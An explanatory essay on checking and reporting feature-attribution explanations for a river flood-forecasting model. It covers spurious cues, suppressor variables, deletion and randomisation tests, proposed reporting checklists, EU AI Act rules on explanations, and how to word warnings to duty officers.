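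For other questions, Bilodeau and his co-authors recommend querying the model directly. Once the question is stated precisely, running the model repeatedly can do better than many more complex attribution methods. In the example, one run at U = 1.1 gives the answer. A deletion test is also a direct query, so the theorem supports running deletion tests and doesn't cast doubt on their results.

In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025, revised November 2026) examine what a reader must know in advance for an explanation to help. They start with every model the reader considers possible, keep those that give tonight's forecast, and then keep those that also give tonight's explanation. They call the explanation informative if the last step rules out some patterns of prediction on other inputs. By this definition, SHAP is informative about shallow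 decision trees but not about trees of unlimited depth, and slopes are informative about functions with low slopes and little curvature but not about smooth functions in general. The negative results also hold for any finite number of explanations, so collecting more of them doesn't solve the problem.

The river model shows why a limit on curvature helps. If the centre knew that the slope changes by at most 4 per unit of upstream level, a slope of 0.9 at U = 1 would guarantee that the forecast rises by 7 to 11 centimetres when U reaches 1.1. Without such a limit, the slope at U = 1 guarantees nothing about the forecast at 1.1. A reporter who wants to write that the forecast will rise with the river therefore needs either extra model runs or a known limit on how quickly the slope can change, and should say which one supports the claim.

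### Cues that are absent tonight

Suppose the flood model had a fifth input, a maintenance code that technicians enter at the upstream gauge. In the training records the code appears mostly during big storms, because that is when the gauge breaks, so the model has learned to add 0.8 metres when a code is present. The explanation compares tonight with a quiet day, and neither has a code, so the code scores 0. This explanation is faithful and passes every test, but the forecast would still rise by 0.8 metres if a technician serviced the gauge on a dry afternoon and entered a code.

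Julius Adebayo, who led the work on the randomisation test, later studied this problem in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022). He and his colleagues trained image classifiers to rely on cues unrelated to the task. In one case, they added a hospital's tag to hand X-rays of children who had not reached puberty, so that a network trained to estimate bone age could use the tag instead of the bones. They also used a striped pattern and a blurred background as cues, and worked with knee X-rays and photographs of dogs.

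To confirm that a model relied on a cue, the researchers added the cue to pictures that the model had put in other classes and counted how many switched to the class associated with the cue. They called a model spurious if more than 85% of the pictures switched, and normal if fewer than 10% switched for every cue and class. They then compared the explanations for spurious models with those for normal models.

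Attribution maps could reveal the tag and the stripes when the researchers knew what to look for and applied the maps to pictures that contained them. The maps were less effective for the blur. When the pictures did not contain the cue, none of the explanations could conclusively show that a model relied on it. Attributions also wrongly pointed to a cue in models that did not use it.

The researchers then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model, how strongly they would recommend using a dog-breed classifier. Some saw only its predictions, and the others also saw one of three kinds of explanation. None of the explanations helped people who had not heard about possible cues. Among those who had, the researchers found evidence of a benefit only for a method that tests the model for a concept the user names, and only when the cue was visible.

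Some of these results don't count against the explanations. When a picture has no tag, there is little reason for a faithful explanation of the prediction to mention tags, just as there is no reason for tonight's flood explanation to mention the maintenance code. The false alarms are harder to excuse. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) defends explanation methods on different grounds, arguing that explanations often contain information about a model's reliance on such cues, but in forms that people tend not to notice. That is encouraging for researchers who can build models with and without the cue, but less useful to a warning centre that has one model and doesn't know what the cue might be.

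A centre can borrow the researchers' method for confirming a cue. It can list inputs that should not matter, such as maintenance codes, station numbers and markers for missing data, switch each one on in a few hundred ordinary records, and count how many forecasts cross the warning level. This finds only cues that somebody thought to test, so the report should name those cues and avoid claiming in general that the model uses nothing improper.

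### Useful inputs with no relation to floods

An input's high score can also be accurate and still mislead. Suppose the upstream sensor sits on the riverbed and measures the combined pressure of the water and the air above it. The model subtracts a barometer reading to recover the water level. In suitable units, with normal conditions at 0, the sensor reads G = U + A, where U is the water level and A is the air pressure, and the upstream term in the flood model becomes 0.9(G − A).

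Tonight U = 1 and air pressure is low, at A = −0.5, so the sensor reads 0.5. The sensor and the barometer each score 0.45 metres. Suppose also that air pressure in this valley has no relation to floods. The barometer's score is still justified, because the model needs the barometer to interpret the sensor correctly. Setting the barometer to normal lowers the forecast by 0.45 metres, so the explanation passes the deletion test. A reader who sees "low air pressure: +0.45 metres" will probably conclude that low pressure brings floods, which is false in this valley.

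Statisticians call an input like this a suppressor variable. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) gives a medical example. A disease may depend on blood pressure but not on age, while normal blood pressure changes with age. A good model then uses age to correct the blood pressure reading, so age receives a score although it has no relation to the disease. In another example, an input is unrelated to the outcome, but its noise is correlated with the noise in a useful input. The best linear model gives the unrelated input −c × s₁/s₂ times the useful input's weight, where c is the correlation between the two noises and s₁ and s₂ are their standard deviations. With the paper's illustrative variances (0.8 and 0.5) and a correlation of 0.8, the unrelated input gets the larger weight in absolute value.

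Their list of procedures that credit suppressors includes Integrated Gradients, Shapley values, LIME and the deletion test, so deletion can't expose the problem. A reader can't identify a suppressor by its score either. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) points out that explanation methods do not distinguish suppressors from confounders, which influence both the inputs and the outcome. The barometer's 0.45 metres would look the same if low-pressure storms caused the floods.

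Haufe and colleagues conclude that a method should credit only inputs with a statistical association with the outcome if people will use it to check models, make discoveries or choose treatments. That seems right for discoveries and treatments, but it is too strict for checking a model, because the duty officer needs to know that the forecast depends on a barometer that could fail. It is better to change the wording to "The forecast uses the barometer to correct the river sensor", which is true and unlikely to mislead anyone.

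Deleting the barometer reading imitates a broken instrument, because the test changes that reading alone. If the air pressure itself returned to normal, the riverbed sensor would change too, and the forecast would not change. The test therefore shows how the forecast responds to a faulty barometer reading, but gives little information about how it would respond to different weather.

### From the model to the river

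The more wrong a model is, the more a faithful explanation of it misleads readers about the world. Suppose the town has widened its channel since the training records ended, and each unit of upstream level now raises the river by 0.5 metres instead of 0.9. "The upstream level added 0.9 metres to the forecast" still describes the model faithfully. But an engineer who took it as a fact about the river would expect closing an upstream sluice to lower the flood by 0.9 metres, when it would actually lower it by 0.5 metres.

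*Evaluating Explainability* (Lago, Zamzmi and colleagues, 2025) gives a medical example in which a flawed classifier separates sick from healthy patients by reading patient information in the background of the image. An explanation that highlights the background describes the classifier correctly, but anyone who mistook it for medical knowledge would learn nothing about tumours.

To write that rain or the upstream level is raising the river, the centre needs evidence from outside the model:

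| Evidence | How to get it for the river | Claim it would support |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic data with known answers | Simulate a river whose causes the analyst has set, train the same kind of model on it and compare the scores with those causes | The method can find the causes in a river like the simulated one |
| Physical experiment | Release water from the upstream dam on a dry day and measure the rise in the town | A higher river upstream raises the river in the town by this much in dry conditions |
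| Causal study of past storms | Compare storms with similar rain on wet and dry soil, adjusting for their other differences | Wet soil made past floods worse, if the study's assumptions hold |

Synthetic data is the easiest to get but least resembles the flood being forecast. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) shows how to make it. The analyst defines an important input as one with a statistical relation to the outcome, then generates records that contain both important inputs and suppressors. A flood centre could add a fake barometer to its simulated river as a suppressor and check whether the explanations wrongly mark it as important. The deletion test can't replace this step, since Baer and colleagues found only a weak relation between deletion scores and the positions of patterns they had planted.

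A dam release is much stronger evidence, because somebody changes the river and measures what happens. But the result may not carry over to a night of heavy rain, when the channel is already full. Nobody can control the rain, so the centre has to rely on past storms to study its effects. Wet soil and a high river tend to occur together, and anyone who compares storms without accounting for this will mistake the river's effect for the soil's. Sarpong and Commey list the handling of such confounding as an open problem for attribution methods. They also note that most attributions support causal claims only under assumptions about how the data arose, and that analysts rarely state these assumptions.

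A hydrologist may already know from physics that rain on saturated ground raises rivers. The bulletin can then report this as the hydrologist's judgement, in a separate sentence from the model's explanation.

### The written record

Behind every explanation that the centre releases there should be a record with enough detail for a second analyst to repeat the work. For tonight's forecast, with the inputs grouped as in the test plan, it could look like this:

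| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | Rain with soil wetness raised the forecast more than any other group |
| Model and output | The version in use tonight; rise at the town gauge, six hours ahead, in metres |
| Method and settings | Integrated Gradients, exact calculation, signed scores; no other method tried |
| Baseline | Quiet day: usual river level, no rain, dry soil, normal temperature |
| Scores | Rain with soil wetness 1.2; upstream level 0.9; temperature −0.05 |
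| Randomisation | Average rank correlation with 1,000 random models: 0.0. Control, ranking by input size: 1.0 |
| Reruns | Same ranking in 20 of 20; the method has no random step. Control, a new random order each time: average correlation between runs 0.0 |
| Gauge error | Rain with soil wetness scores 0.97 to 1.45, upstream level 0.86 to 0.95; the order never changes |
| Deletion, one group at a time | Forecast falls by 1.2 without rain and soil wetness and by 0.9 without the upstream level; it rises by 0.05 without temperature |
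| Deletion in order | AOPC over two removals: 1.65. Control, random order: 1.04. One of the six possible orders scores this well |
| Refits | One; the same group ranks first |
| Failures | With replacement values from an average autumn day, removing rain and soil wetness lowers the forecast by only 0.6, less than the upstream level's 0.9 |
| Not tested | Whether the records contain similar nights without rain; cues absent tonight; any causal claim |
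| Verdict | Narrower claim: name the comparison |

People are most tempted to leave out the last few rows. Without the failure, a reader would see only passes and assume that the ranking holds for any sensible comparison. The entry about other methods shows that this was one planned test, not the best of several. The record should also include any dated changes to the test plan.

A reader also needs the controls to interpret the numbers. For example, one in six random orders would match the AOPC of 1.65, so that score alone is weak evidence.

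### Two proposals for a standard report

Researchers have proposed standard formats for such a record. In July 2026, Sarpong and Commey proposed ten items for studies that use local additive attributions, which divide a single prediction among its inputs. In June 2025, Lago and colleagues at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published a framework for explanations in AI medical devices. It combines a description of the method with scores on four criteria.

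| | Sarpong and Commey | Lago and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Must state it | No separate entry |
| Randomisation | At least one result | One of several ways to measure fidelity |
| Faithfulness | At least one measure | Required, under the name fidelity |
| Stability | At least one measure | Required first, under the name consistency |
| Agreement with experts | Not an item | Required, under the name plausibility |
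| Usefulness to the people who act | Not an item | Required, through studies with medical professionals |
| Known weaknesses | Must list those that apply | Must list limitations and failure cases |
| Pass marks | None | None |

The checklist is stronger on the details needed to repeat the calculation. The heading of its ninth item mistakenly says "faithfulness or stability metric", while the text beneath requires at least one of each. This mismatch may be why one of the checklist's own worked examples leaves out stability. A centre that adopts the checklist should follow the text.

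The FDA researchers pay more attention to the people who will use the explanation. They tested two heatmap methods on synthetic mammograms by varying the X-ray dose and rotating the image, as might happen in a clinic. The heatmaps changed noticeably even though the model's accuracy stayed steady.

Lago and colleagues' order of testing is harder to defend. A method has to pass tests of consistency, then plausibility, then fidelity, before medical experts judge its usefulness. But the explanation that exposed the classifier using patient information in the background would do badly on plausibility, because it doesn't highlight the tumour. A developer who followed the order strictly would discard it before finding out that it was faithful, and so lose the best clue that the classifier was flawed. Lago and colleagues do say that developers should assess plausibility and fidelity independently,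 but a flood centre should go further and test fidelity first.

Neither proposal is an agreed minimum. Sarpong and Commey call theirs a proposal that the research community has not ratified. Lago and colleagues hope to start a discussion and say they know of no clear consensus on what makes an explanation good. They work for a regulator, but device makers are not required to follow their paper. Neither format requires a control beside each measure, though a centre can easily add one.

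### What EU law requires

The European Union's AI Act has two articles on explaining the output of high-risk systems. As Haufe and colleagues note, Article 13 requires developers to design these systems so that the organisations using them can interpret the output and use it appropriately. The accompanying instructions must also describe, where applicable, how the system can help explain its output.

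Article 86 gives people the right to ask an organisation for a clear and meaningful explanation of a decision it made using certain high-risk systems. The right applies if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them and they believe it has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. The explanation has to cover the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements, but it doesn't have to include a list of inputs with scores.

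Article 13 does not apply yet. In July 2026 the EU adopted an amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026), that postponed most of the rules for high-risk systems. According to European Parliament Research's timeline *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026), the rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already regulated by the other EU safety laws listed in Annex I.

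The position of Article 86 is less clear. The law firm Steptoe writes in *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* that the postponement covers Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III and leaves unchanged the dates of obligations it doesn't specifically address. Article 86 is in a different chapter, so it has formally applied since the Act's general application date of 2 August 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk are in one of the postponed sections. Lawyers could reasonably disagree about whether anyone can use the right it grants before December 2027.

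Many safety-relevant forecasts may fall outside one or both articles. Annex III includes AI safety components in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity, which could cover a forecast that helps to run a power grid, but Article 86 excludes them. A hospital tool that predicts a patient's decline is more likely to count as high-risk because it is a medical device, in which case the 2028 date would apply. A public flood forecast isn't clearly on the list, and a warning to a whole town is hard to describe as a decision about one person. A centre should get legal advice on its own system.

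Neither article requires anyone to test whether an explanation is faithful, so a centre that runs the three tests is currently doing more than they require. A regulator could argue that an explanation unrelated to the model's workings doesn't help anyone interpret the output, but Article 13 contains no procedure or pass mark for testing this. Technical standards might eventually supply one, and the Act presumes that a system that meets the official standards complies with the matching requirements. By October 2026, only the quality management standard for high-risk systems had appeared, and the others were still in development.

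### Three ways to word the flood explanation

Few people in the warning room will read the record, so the bulletin has to express the verdict in a few sentences. If rain on wet soil had also come first in the comparison with an average autumn day, the claim would have been supported as it stood, and the bulletin could read:

> The model forecasts a rise of 2.25 metres at the town gauge in six hours. Compared with a quiet day on dry soil, rain on wet soil added the most to this forecast, about 1.2 metres. The high river upstream added about 0.9 metres. We have tested these reasons against the model. They describe how the model made the forecast, but they don't prove what is making the river rise.

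Tonight's explanation failed that second comparison, so the centre has to narrow it:

> The model forecasts a rise of 2.25 metres at the town gauge in six hours. Rain on wet soil and the high river upstream both added to this forecast. The rain added more than the river when the comparison is with a quiet day on dry soil, but the river added more when the comparison is with an average autumn day. These reasons describe how the model made the forecast and do not prove what is making the river rise.

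This version is less tidy, but it is also more useful to an officer who was about to send the only available crew to check the rain gauges. If the explanation had failed the randomisation test, or a deletion test that the follow-up experiments could not account for, the centre would withhold it:

> The model forecasts a rise of 2.25 metres at the town gauge in six hours. We are not giving reasons for this forecast because the explanation failed a check. The check tested only the explanation, so its failure is not a reason to ignore the forecast.

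All three versions begin with the forecast, which doesn't depend on the verdict. The first two use "added to this forecast" instead of "drove" or "because of", which most people read as statements about the river. They also avoid the word "verified", which readers could easily apply to the forecast. The withheld version includes the fact that an explanation existed and failed. If the reasons disappeared from the screen without comment, officers might assume a software fault and look up last night's reasons.

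### When the duty officer cannot wait

If the officer has to decide before the tests are finished, the centre should send the forecast with the model's record of accuracy, say that testing of the explanation is unfinished, and give a time for the result. It should also ask the officer not to trust the forecast more because the explanation's list looks sensible, or override it because the list looks odd. The officer can still use the list to decide which instrument to check first, provided that the others get checked too.

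A few direct runs of the model are more useful here than any explanation. Tonight's forecast falls to 1.35 metres when the upstream level is set to normal, and to 1.05 metres when the inputs are instead set to no rain and dry soil. Suppose the centre closes the riverside road at a forecast of 1 metre and evacuates the nearest street at 2 metres. The officer can close the road now, because the forecast stays above 1 metre even if one of these two sets of readings is completely wrong. The evacuation depends on both sets, so somebody should phone the upstream gauge station and compare the rain gauges with the radar while others get the buses ready.

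These runs take seconds and need no ranking. But the model's training data may include few nights with a high river and no rain, so the officer should treat 1.05 and 1.35 as rough figures. If neither reading can be confirmed in time, the officer should follow the forecast and the centre's usual rules for acting on it. When the test results arrive, the centre should send them to everyone who received the untested explanation, including those who have already acted on it.
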